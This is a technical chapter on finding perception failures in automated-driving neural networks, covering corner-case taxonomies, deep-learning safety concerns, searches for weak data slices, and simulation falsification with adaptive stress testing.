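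## Classifying unusual inputs and weaknesses of deep networks

When a network misses a car on a trailer in good light, an analyst can ask what is unusual about the scene or what is weak in the network. Researchers use corner-case levels to classify unusual inputs and situations that perception is likely to handle badly, and lists of safety concerns to classify the weaknesses of deep neural networks, which have many layers of learned weights.

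### Levels of unusual input

In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021), Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues sort camera inputs into five levels, which they first proposed in 2020. They order the levels by how hard a corner case is to detect in theory, and suggest detection methods for each.

| Level | What is unusual | Example | One way to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
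| Pixel | The values of some or all pixels | The car turns west and the setting sun blinds the camera | Train a classifier to recognise overexposed images |
| Domain | The look of the whole scene | A network trained in cities drives in the countryside | Measure how far the network's internal features are from those of training images |
| Object | An object of an unknown kind | A bear stands in a residential street | Flag areas where several trained networks disagree |
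| Scene | Familiar objects in an unusual number or place | A demonstration fills the street | Count the people and compare the number with a threshold |
| Scenario | A pattern over several frames | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | Predict the next frame and compare it with the real one |

The low sun is a pixel-level problem, and problems at this level are the easiest to detect. The car can slow down in response to a warning that the image is overexposed, even though the warning does not reveal the stopped vehicle. Developers can train pixel-level detectors on examples because faults such as dead pixels are easy to simulate. At the object level, Breitenstein and colleagues recommend training detectors only on normal data, because a detector trained on examples of unusual objects may find only similar ones.

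An entry on any level is only a potential triggering condition, because the levels do not rank inputs by danger. At the scenario level, for example, joining a motorway for the first time is new to the network but no more dangerous than usual, while overtaking a cyclist is familiar but risky.

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein et al., 2021) extends the scheme to lidar and radar. It groups the levels into a sensor layer, a content layer (domain, object and scene) and a temporal layer (scenario). The sensor layer replaces the pixel level with a hardware level and a physical level. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) includes a version of the paper's table, in which a dead pixel is a hardware case and dirt on the lens is a physical one. For lidar, the split separates laser errors from disturbances of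 the beam. The split between hardware and physical cases roughly follows the boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so it helps a team decide who should handle an entry. The 2021 paper also adds a method layer for corner cases that come from the learned model.

### A property of the world or of the network

The method layer does not fit well with the other layers, because researchers disagree about what makes something a corner case. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) require a corner case to involve an unpredictable, relevant object or class in a relevant location. These criteria mostly describe the road. Heller and Gurung, in *Highly Automated Corner Cases Extraction*, instead define corner cases as inputs on which the network performs unexpectedly badly. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*,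 combine the two approaches by considering how relevant a failed detection is to driving.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to definitions based on examples. They point out that Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, class a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Their own definition depends on the training data. An input x with the correct label y is a corner case if

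P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. A *semantic* corner case is a new kind of object in an otherwise familiar image. A *covariate* corner case changes the whole image, as fog does, while the objects remain familiar. If developers add enough foggy images to the training data, fog stops being a corner case. The definition covers the first four levels reasonably well, but not a child hidden behind a parked car, because the danger there comes from what no single image shows.

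Nobody can calculate P directly for camera images. Schmidt and colleagues therefore pass each image through part of a trained network, average the features over the image, and measure the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. In another version, they fit a Gaussian mixture to the features of the training images and calculate how probable the new image is under it. Both versions depend on what the network has learned to represent, although the definition was meant to depend only on data.

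The experiments used Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in good weather, mostly from Germany, for training and added artificial fog to its images. With visibility of about 600 metres, the bell-curve version rated a foggy image as more unusual than a clear one in 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With visibility of about 150 metres, it did so in 98.5%. One network's labelling accuracy fell by about seven points between those two fog densities, so the lighter fog was harder to detect but also did less harm.

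The method separated images from other data sets almost perfectly, with scores above 99% for India and A2D2, another German data set. The score for A2D2 suggests that the method partly recognises a different camera. Fog added to pictures from the same camera was much harder to detect.

Another experiment gives better evidence that whether an input is a corner case depends on the network. Schmidt and colleagues added fog to Lost & Found, a data set of small obstacles on the road, and tested two networks, both trained on Cityscapes. They measured average precision, which is high when a network marks most obstacle pixels and few others. In the densest fog, it fell from 55.8% to 50.1% for one network and rose from 66.6% to 69.6% for the other.

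A safety analysis has to define triggering conditions relative to a specific network, because the same glare may be a triggering condition for one car and not for another. Analysts still need descriptions of the world, because a test driver can look for a bear or a flooded road but not for "an input with low density". The levels help generate candidate conditions, which the team then has to test again for each new version of the network.

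### CODA and newer tests

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a data set of 1,500 real driving scenes with 5,937 corner-case objects in 34 classes. Each object blocks or is about to block a possible path of the car, and is either outside the common classes or an unusual member of one. Most scenes come from ONCE, a collection of about a million scenes. Software grouped the lidar points into objects, then removed buildings and other background, then anything that an existing detector recognised as a common object. People checked the remaining scenes, about a tenth of the total, and kept 1,057.

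The best detector had an average recall of 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on the data set for which its developers had trained it. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict rules for how well the box must fit. If a box needs only half overlap, the same detector found 23.2% of the objects, a figure that is more relevant to braking but still poor. A detector can also raise its recall by guessing more boxes. Of two detectors trained on the same data, one scored 11.9% with an average of 86 boxes per image and the other 8.3% with 21. When Li and colleagues counted at most ten boxes per image, the two scores were almost equal.

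CODA also mixes the competing definitions. Its selection software kept objects that one particular detector had failed to recognise, so the set partly reflects that detector's weaknesses. Most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar items, which are familiar to drivers who regularly pass roadworks but are corner cases for a network that never learned a class for them.

Newer methods do much better on related data. RoadAnomaly has 60 images of road scenes with unusual objects, which methods must mark pixel by pixel. In a comparison in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025), the best method, OodDINO, reached an average precision of 95.2%. With its threshold set to detect 95% of the unusual pixels, it wrongly flagged 2.1% of the ordinary ones. That is about 20,000 pixels in a one-megapixel image, enough to cause needless braking if they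 form a patch on the road ahead. Sixty images are also too few to estimate how often a car would miss something dangerous.

### Safety concerns in deep networks

In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch (2020) listed nine underlying problems with deep networks in perception, which they called safety concerns. Some lead directly to a functional insufficiency, while others make one hard to find. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) expanded the list to 14 and grouped the concerns by source: the open world, the data, the network and its evaluation.

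They place a concern one step before the functional insufficiency in ISO's causal chain. In their example, the developers never trained a network on a certain kind of stop sign (the concern), so it cannot recognise such signs (the insufficiency). When the car encounters one (the triggering condition), perception identifies it as a different sign. If that sign also requires the car to stop, no hazard follows.

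**Training data that misrepresent the road.** A network learns from the examples that developers happen to record, and standard training weights them equally, so a rare but deadly situation has little influence on the result. Analysts can list the factors in the ODD, such as weather, road types and the mounting position of the camera, and count how often each value appears in the data. Willers and colleagues recommend planning the recordings around such a list, then using a second network to look for gaps in the raw images that the list does not reveal. Abrecht and colleagues divide the problem into four parts: an ODD that nobody can fully specify, gaps in coverage, biases, and a mismatch between the data and the car's actual surroundings or sensors. Adding examples of rare cases to fill a gap can also hurt performance on common ones.

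**Change over time.** Even a perfect data set goes out of date, an effect called distribution shift. Many older data sets contain no electric scooters, and a network trained on such data would generally label a rider as a pedestrian. Analysts can compare the error rate on recent recordings with the rate at release. The proposed remedy is for cars to send unfamiliar data to the developers, who retrain the network, validate it and install the new version. Willers and colleagues are wary of letting the network learn in the car, because the car has little computing power for validation and few reliable labels.

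**Overconfident outputs.** Many networks end with a step called softmax, which turns the outputs into scores for the known classes that add up to one. An unknown object must receive one of those classes, and its score can be very high even if nothing like it was in the training data. To check the scores, analysts sort predictions into bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin × |share correct − average score|)

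Suppose half of the predictions have scores around 0.9 and 96% of them are correct, while the other half have scores around 0.6 and 51% are correct. The calibration error is 7.5 percentage points with two bins but 1.5 with one, so a team has to fix the number of bins in advance.

Developers can rescale the confidence scores afterwards, or run the network several times with random parts switched off and treat disagreement as uncertainty. Neither method is fully reliable on unfamiliar data, where a warning matters most. Schmidt and colleagues averaged one network's uncertainty over each image and found it was lower for the Indian scenes than for the familiar ones in about 90% of pairs. Good calibration also doesn't help when the detector outputs nothing for a vehicle.

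Deep networks can be **brittle**, meaning that a change that leaves an image's meaning intact, such as noise or a slight rotation, can completely alter the output. Analysts can increase blur, noise or smudges step by step and record when detections disappear. One remedy is to train the network on the most damaging alterations a search can find. Abrecht and colleagues warn that this training can reduce accuracy on normal images or robustness to other disturbances, so analysts have to repeat their earlier tests.

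**Spurious cues.** Networks learn correlations, some of which have nothing to do with the object itself. Abrecht and colleagues treat this as a form of brittleness. In their example, a network classified a monkey as a person after someone pasted a guitar over the picture. A car detector might similarly rely on the shadow between a car's wheels and the road, which is missing when the car is on a trailer. An analyst could test this by editing the shadow out of ordinary images and counting the lost detections. If there are many, the developers need examples in which car and shadow occur separately.

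Label errors train the network to give wrong answers and distort the tests that should expose them. In low sun, an annotator may not see the stopped vehicle either. Willers and colleagues call for strict labelling guidelines and checks. For glare, a useful check would be to relabel a sample using lidar or earlier and later frames.

**Opaque reasoning** means that engineers cannot trace a network's output to a cause they understand. This makes weaknesses harder to find, though it does not itself make the network miss anything. Heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output can suggest that the network relies on a spurious cue. The analyst should check this by editing images, because heat maps may be misleading.

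The remaining concerns mostly affect how far a team can trust its training and tests. If neighbouring frames from one drive end up in both the training and test data, the network looks better than it is. Cityscapes avoids this by assigning each city to only one of the two. Training can also put too little weight on dangerous errors, because a standard loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, does not penalise mistaking a person for road more than mistaking a bus for a truck.

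### Matching conditions to concerns

Abrecht and colleagues argue that fixing an error directly is not enough, because the same error can have different sources that need different remedies. In the low-sun case, more recordings help if the training data contain few such scenes, but not if annotators overlooked the vehicles in the glare. The following pairings are starting points for finding the source of an error.

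| Condition | Level | Concern it may expose | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle against a low sun | Pixel | Gaps in the data, label errors or brittleness | Number of such scenes, a second labelling, misses as glare increases |
| First use in another country | Domain | Data mismatch and overconfidence | Calibration error on local recordings |
| New type of scooter | Object | Change over time | Errors on recent recordings |
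| Car on a trailer | Scene | Spurious cues | Detections lost when the shadow is edited out |
| Person stepping out from behind a trailer | Scenario | Test scores that ignore safety | Time from first visibility to detection |

A team can use such a table to decide what to measure in the network for a given condition. The team can also start from a concern, such as spurious cues, and use the table to think of other familiar objects in odd places, such as a boat on a roof rack.

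Abrecht and colleagues name ISO/PAS 8800 among the standards inspired by the concept of safety concerns. Its requirements for data sets and safety arguments leave out the details of deep networks, which a list of concerns can supply. For example, "overconfident outputs" might become a limit on calibration error in glare. Such limits are hard to choose. Willers and colleagues concede that nobody knows in general when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, and that many thresholds cannot be calculated. A team can at least derive some of them from the vehicle, as with the 12 frames that the car in the low sun can safely lose.

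### Large pretrained models

Foundation models, pretrained on very large and varied data, may already have learned about bears and fallen trees. *2COOOL* (2025) describes these models as a promising direction because driving data sets, even those with dozens of classes, still lack rare examples.

Results with foundation models are mixed. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* uses one without further training and reaches an average precision of only 50.0% on RoadAnomaly. Another training-free method in the comparison reaches 85.6%, so the lack of training cannot fully explain the low score. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) adds a depth estimate and looks for obstacles only on the road. It does well on data sets where the obstacles are on the road and worse on RoadAnomaly,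 which also contains unusual objects on pavements and in the sky. Searching only the road is sensible for braking, but it would miss an animal about to run out from the verge.

On a general benchmark without driving scenes, *CODE* (2026) found 86.0% of the objects from unknown classes, while three earlier methods found 24.6% to 65.1%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) uses a pretrained model in a smaller role. Its software looks for gaps in the area a network has marked as road, then uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to discard gaps that look like familiar things.

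These models reduce some gaps in coverage, but every concern on the list remains, and some become harder to check. A carmaker can count the foggy scenes in its own recordings, but it usually cannot do so in a supplier's pretraining data or easily rule out that the supplier trained on the test images. In a system like Yan and Elger's, the text prompts become part of the specification, so a badly chosen prompt could make the software discard a real obstacle.

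### Whether the lists help to find failures

There is little evidence that such classifications help teams find more failures. Abrecht and colleagues report that a German research project, Safe AI for Automated Driving, used the safety concerns to structure its safety argument and develop countermeasures, but not whether it found failures it would otherwise have missed. The stereo-matching tests of the *CV-HAZOP* checklist did not measure this either. Researchers could test this directly by giving two teams the same network and amount of time, giving only one of them a classification, and comparing the distinct failures each team confirms.

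Categories make it easier to search existing recordings. *VLM-C4L* (2025) uses models that process both images and text to select scenes for retraining, and extracted 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog from a later, larger release of CODA. But someone first had to decide that glare and fog mattered. Willers and colleagues point out that people describe a difficult scene by its meaning, while a network responds to pixel values. Its hardest cases may therefore not match any category people would think of, so engineers have to look for them in the network's errors.

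## Finding groups of data on which a model underperforms

Engineers can search a network's errors for weaknesses that nobody has listed, as long as the test data contain examples of them. They look for slices, which are subsets of the data whose samples share a describable property, such as showing pedestrians at night.

An average score can hide poor performance on one slice of the data, as it did with the vehicles in low sun. A detector that finds 95% of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set may find only 60% of the 200 who wear dark clothes at dusk. Those 200 are 2% of the pedestrians but account for 16% of the misses (80 of 500).

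### What counts as a weak slice

A systematic weakness has to affect enough examples, by a large enough margin, that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a study of how people interpret slices, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measure the margin as a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on all images of the class − accuracy on the slice

Under one absolute rule, a slice of the data is weak if its error rate is more than 20 percentage points above the average. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses a relative rule, under which a slice is weak if its error rate is at least 1.5 times the average. If the average error rate is 5%, a slice is weak from 7.5% under the relative rule, but only above 25% under the absolute rule. Neither threshold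 is based on how much error the vehicle can tolerate. Both rules compare slices with the average, so a network that misses a third of pedestrians in every slice has no weak slices.

If the detector finds 120 of 200 people in a slice, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 53% to 67%. If it finds 6 of 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. A detector with 95% recall would find 6 or fewer of 10 people only about once in 1,000 samples, so this result would look convincing if only one slice had been tested. But a program that checks several thousand slices this small will find a few such results by chance.

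### Searching by known attributes

If every pedestrian in the test set has labels for attributes such as age and clothing, a program can calculate the error rate for each attribute and each combination. Few image collections have such labels, so Gannamaneni and colleagues generate them with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They cut each pedestrian out of the image and use CLIP to select between descriptions such as "young" and "adult". They leave out people who occupy few pixels, partly because size would otherwise dominate the results.

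An algorithm called SliceLine then ranks the slices by a score that rewards high error and penalises small size:

score = 0.95 × (slice error − average error) / average error − 0.05 × (total size − slice size) / slice size

With an average error of 5%, a slice with 40% error that makes up 2% of the data scores 4.2, while a slice with 50% error that makes up 1% scores only 3.6. The settings also exclude any slice smaller than 1% of the data, so a team concerned about wheelchair users may have to test them separately.

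Nine attributes with two values each give 18 single slices and 144 pairs. Even if the network had no weakness, a test at the 5% level would flag about eight of these 162 slices. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by 162. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 162, and flags every slice up to that rank. Gannamaneni and colleagues rank slices by score rather than significance, so a team using their method should confirm the top slices on new data.

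CLIP also makes mistakes. When people checked 60 images per attribute, the label "young" was right for 69% of them in BDD100k, a set of American street scenes, and for 42% in RailSem19, a railway set. Such mistakes usually hide a weakness, because mislabelled adults dilute the slice of children. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with the precision of each label, the share of its uses that are right:

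corrected error = (error in slice × precision of other label − error outside slice × (1 − precision of slice label)) / (sum of the two precisions − 1)

Suppose the label "young" is correct for 60% of the people given it and "adult" for 95%, and the detector misses 20% of the people labelled "young" and 6% of those labelled "adult". The corrected miss rate for young people is then (0.20 × 0.95 − 0.06 × 0.40) / 0.55, or about 30%.

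The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but both may fail on a child in deep shadow. It also becomes unstable as the sum of the two precisions approaches 1. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested it on celebrity photographs with reliable labels, where a classifier often failed to recognise people in hats as people. For women in hats, the true error was 69%, the uncorrected estimate 38% and the corrected estimate 61%. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true error of 51%.

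They then applied the method to three networks that detect or outline pedestrians.

| Data set | Average error | Slice with the highest error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | 5.7% | Sharp image, partly hidden | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% |
| RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 100% |

These numbers are less reliable than the method. All five of the top slices in BDD100k include the label "not blurry", which was correct in only 48% of the checked images. The two precisions for blur add up to 1.19, so the formula magnifies errors about fivefold. It is also hard to believe that sharp pedestrians are harder to detect. The finding about hidden pedestrians is more plausible, and its labels came with the data set. The 100% for RailSem19 cannot be right either, because the gap of 46 points that Gannamaneni and colleagues list for this slice implies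 an error of 110%, which they evidently capped.

### Searching without attributes

An attribute search cannot find a weakness that depends on an attribute missing from its list. Other methods start from an embedding, a set of numbers that a network computes for each image so that similar images lie close together. Spotlight (2022) searches the tested network's own embedding for regions with high error. A person must then work out what the images in a region have in common.

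*Domino* (2022) automates that step. It uses an embedding shared by images and text, groups images that look alike and produce similar errors, and picks phrases close to each group in the embedding. The phrases can be unhelpful. On the celebrity photographs, Gannamaneni and colleagues found that Domino's first group contained 64% of all missed people and had descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". Their comparison favours their own method because it measures overlap with groups built from their attribute list.

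*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the search to object detectors. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, and others come from captions of image regions. A second model scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each condition. The software keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on about 12,000 images for which researchers had manually defined 21 slices where detection was weak. Of the ten objects that the method ranked highest for each slice, 73% belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. The method also produced only 102 slices, while HiBug2 produced 3,666. Sentences can express relations that tags don't capture, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. When Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to such bicycles in training, a detector's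 average precision for bicycles rose to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining on bicycle images.

The benchmark is easier than a real search because Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside the defined slices with correct answers. Conditions from the language model alone reached 62%, compared with 21% for those from the captions alone. Most of the success therefore came from difficulties that a language model could guess without seeing the data, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can find unexpected weaknesses.

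Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that a description from an outside model may have little to do with why the tested network failed. They use networks that first predict named concepts and then base their answer on those concepts. Their method changes one concept at a time to identify which ones cause the errors, then groups the failures by those concepts. This ties the explanation to the network's own computation, but the method needs a layer of concepts that ordinary detectors lack.

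### Generating rare groups

Some groups are too rare for any search of existing images to find enough examples. If 0.5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, 20% of the images show night and 2% show snow, and these attributes are independent, a set of 100,000 pedestrians contains about two wheelchair users on a snowy night. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) generates the missing images instead. Its method, PromptAttack, turns combinations of attributes into prompts for a text-to-image model and runs the classifier on the generated images.

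A team could generate 500 images of such wheelchair users in an afternoon, but the prompt then serves as the label. If the generator leaves out the wheelchair or draws it badly, the test no longer measures performance on the intended case. Metzen and colleagues call for more controllable and reliable image generation. A failure on generated images is therefore a reason to stage or record the real case.

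### How often the searches succeed

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted weaknesses in networks to measure what such methods miss. They trained 100 networks to recognise whether a picture of simple shapes contains a square, and gave each network one to three weaknesses by mislabelling training pictures with certain combinations of features. A weakness counted as found if slices that lay at least 80% within it together covered at least 80% of it. They repeated the experiment with everyday photographs from the COCO data set and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

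| Method | Weaknesses found, simple shapes | Weaknesses found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, compresses the embedding to two dimensions before grouping the images, but it still missed about half of the planted weaknesses in photographs. All the methods did worse when a network had several weaknesses, often because they merged two into one slice. Most also did worse on very specific weaknesses. The planted weaknesses were also extreme. On simple shapes, the networks failed on nearly every picture in the affected group. A detector that still finds 60% of a group gives a much weaker signal, so failing to find a weakness is only weak evidence that the detector has none.

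Finding a slice also doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Johnson and colleagues showed slices from an image-recognition network to 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 slices of up to 20 images each and described in words where the network underperformed. Some slices came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random collections of errors. The researchers were able to check 136 of the 180 descriptions by gathering new images that matched them and measuring the network's accuracy on those images.

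The description was correct in 73% of cases for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms.

The students' descriptions were no more reliable when they fitted more of the images. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. The algorithms select for errors, which can make a harmless property look dangerous. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises 90% of zebras pictured with people. A slice containing only the other 10% would suggest that the network always fails on zebras pictured with people. A team should therefore test each description on new images chosen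 without regard to the network's answer. Johnson and colleagues could not check the 44 descriptions that had fewer than 15 matching images, so their study provides the least evidence about rare groups.

### Children, skin tone and darkness

Pedestrian detection shows how much the result of a slice analysis can depend on the labels. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images. Two people independently labelled gender and age for pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, and one data set already had labels for skin tone. On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap between women and men was only 1.2 points overall, but at night the detectors missed significantly more women.

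The gap for skin tone was 0.44 points overall, 0.15 by day and 3.16 at night. The night-time gap was not statistically significant, but there were only 3,513 skin-tone labels for day and night together, too few to rule out a real difference in the dark. The first version of the paper was titled *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*, a conclusion the revised results no longer support.

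Gannamaneni and colleagues, by contrast, found dark skin in all of the top five slices for Cityscapes. The labels are a more likely reason for this difference than the networks. CLIP labelled 13% of their pedestrians as dark-skinned, whereas Li and colleagues found so few dark-skinned people in CityPersons, which uses the same German street recordings, that they did not label skin tone there. A check of CLIP's labels found that only 55% of the people it had labelled as dark-skinned had dark skin. If CLIP tends to give this label to people in shadow, the slice may partly reflect the network's weakness in poor light. The network had probably also trained on most of these images, so its average error would likely be higher than the reported 1.5% on a new road.

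The gap for children is better established, but its cause is less clear. At the same distance, a child of 1.2 metres appears two thirds as tall in the image as an adult of 1.8 metres. If size explains the gap, a camera with higher resolution may help more than extra pictures of children. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that pedestrians are also missed more often when their lower body is hidden, their legs are together or they are seen from the side.

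### From a slice to a triggering condition

In a weak slice, a shared property of the data correlates with model errors in a test set. Before treating that property as a triggering condition, the team has to show that it causes the errors, describe it as something that occurs in the ODD, and connect it to hazardous behaviour.

In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) present a causal test that takes little computation. They used simulated street scenes containing a set of digital pedestrian figures, and scored how well a network outlined each one from 0 to 1. Pedestrian figures 9 and 23 had the lowest scores. The researchers paired each appearance of a low-scoring figure with the most similar appearance of a high-scoring one, matching distance, visibility, size and position in the image.

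| Weak figure, compared with figure 26 | Gap before matching | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 9 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Figure 23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Figure 9 had merely appeared in harder situations, so more training images of it would probably not have helped. Figure 23 was still hard to outline under equal conditions. However, matching can only remove the influence of recorded attributes, and this analysis left out pedestrians the network missed completely. On real images, a team could use the same approach to compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. The team could also edit the suspected property out of the image, as in the tests for spurious cues.

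The team then needs to describe the property in terms of something a test driver could recognise or stage. "Blurry" is not enough, because it describes the image rather than the road. The slice from the opening example might be described as "a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark hedge, in light below 10 lux". If the ODD excludes such light, the team has to check instead whether the car can detect that it has left the ODD.

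The last step extends the analysis from the detector to the vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO 21448 remains vague about how to turn a risk limit for the vehicle into a performance requirement for a component. The error patterns of Czarnecki and Kuwajima offer one way to do this, but the team then needs recordings of whole approaches to pedestrians in dark clothing, as well as the single images in the slice.

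## Searching simulations for perception failures

Recording whole approaches takes time, and testers cannot safely stage most near-crashes on a road. Engineers therefore simulate many of them, but there are still far too many possible scenarios to try them all. Falsification is a search for a scenario in which the system violates a safety requirement. The engineer chooses the parameters that may vary, such as speed or the position of the sun, and writes the requirement precisely enough for a program to check. After each run, the program calculates how close the system came to a violation and uses the result to choose the next scenario.

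### A score for near misses

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, require a car to stay at least 2 metres from the car ahead. If d(t) is the distance at time t, the robustness score of a run is:

score = minimum over t of (d(t) − 2 m)

A positive score is the margin by which the car met the requirement, and a negative score means the car violated it. Engineers write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. An "always" statement is usually scored by the minimum over time, an "eventually" statement by the maximum over time, and two statements joined by "and" by the lower of their scores.

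In the low-sun example, the car drives at 50 km/h on a dry road and could first detect the stopped vehicle at 40 metres. Suppose the search varies only the sun's height, and the simulated network misses the vehicle for the number of frames shown here.

| Run | Sun above the horizon | Missed frames | Closest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 0 | 17.0 m | +15.0 |
| 2 | 10° | 4 | 11.4 m | +9.4 |
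| 3 | 5° | 9 | 4.5 m | +2.5 |
| 4 | 3° | 11 | 1.7 m | −0.3 |

The score drops in the second run, when the sun is lower, so the program lowers the sun further. The fourth run violates the requirement, although the car does not hit anything. If the program recorded only passes and failures, the first three runs would all be passes and would not show which way to move the sun. When there are more parameters, engineers use general optimisation methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result so that the search doesn't get stuck.

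Distance cannot fall below zero, so every collision scores −2, whether the car hits the vehicle at 5 km/h or 50 km/h. A team that wants to find the most severe crashes therefore needs a requirement that includes impact speed.

### Searching the network and the car separately

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million values, so no program can search all the images a camera might produce. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, reduce the problem by first simulating the car without its network. In one set of runs, a stand-in always recognises the vehicle ahead, and in another it never does. Better perception would not help where the car crashes even with perfect recognition, and the network's errors are harmless where the car stops even with no recognition. The program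 therefore needs to test the network only on the remaining combinations of speed and distance, which Dreossi and colleagues call the region of uncertainty.

Dreossi and colleagues applied this to an emergency brake with a radar that measures distances up to 30 metres and a camera network that warns of vehicles farther away. They generated 1,000 pictures of a car on a desert road, varying its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, an early image classifier, tended to miss the car when it was in the middle of the road rather than in one of the lanes. In a simulation at 43 km/h with the vehicle 45 metres away, such a picture led to a crash with a score of −23.9. When they moved the vehicle to the side, the score rose to +9.1. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this had no effect because the brake does not use the camera at that distance.

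The score of −23.9 is odd because the requirement was only that the distance stay above zero. The model evidently let the car drive through the vehicle. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs only about 12 metres to stop from 43 km/h, well within the radar's range. The crash therefore probably depends on the modelled brake controller as well as the network. This is a reason to examine each failure a search finds before recording a triggering condition for perception.

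### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest score tends to produce extreme scenarios. If the search can make an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment, almost any system will crash, and engineers learn little from the crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) instead search for the most likely way for the system to fail.

Their simulation advances in time steps. At each step t, the surroundings are in a state s and a disturbance x occurs, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's change of direction or an error in a sensor reading. The engineer supplies a model of how probable each disturbance is in each state. The search then looks for the sequence of disturbances that maximises

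p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

among all sequences that end in a failure.

A program called the solver chooses a disturbance, and the simulator applies it and lets the system respond. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how the simulator then returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The solver receives a reward for each step:

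- log p(x | s) for each step before the end of the run
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so more likely sequences earn a higher total. The gap between the bonus and the penalty must be large enough that the solver first searches for any failure and only then for a more likely one. Until it finds a failure, the miss distance guides it as a robustness score would.

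Suppose the detector in the low-sun car misses a vehicle in 2% of frames in ordinary light and 80% in strong glare, and strong glare occurs in 1% of approaches. For simplicity, suppose misses are independent within each condition. The car crashes after 13 misses in a row. The probability of this happening in ordinary light is 0.99 × 0.02¹³ (natural logarithm −50.9), and in glare it is 0.01 × 0.8¹³ (natural logarithm −7.5). Both sequences end in the same crash with the same robustness score, but the glare sequence is about 7 × 10¹⁸ times as likely. Adaptive stress testing would return the glare scenario, which an engineer can act on, rather than 13 unrelated misses on a clear day.

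#### Solvers

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree in which each branch is a disturbance, follows the branches that have earned high rewards, and completes each run with random disturbances. To avoid settling too early on one branch, it adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried:

value of a branch = average reward + c × √(log(visits to the junction) / visits to the branch)

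The constant c determines how much the program explores.

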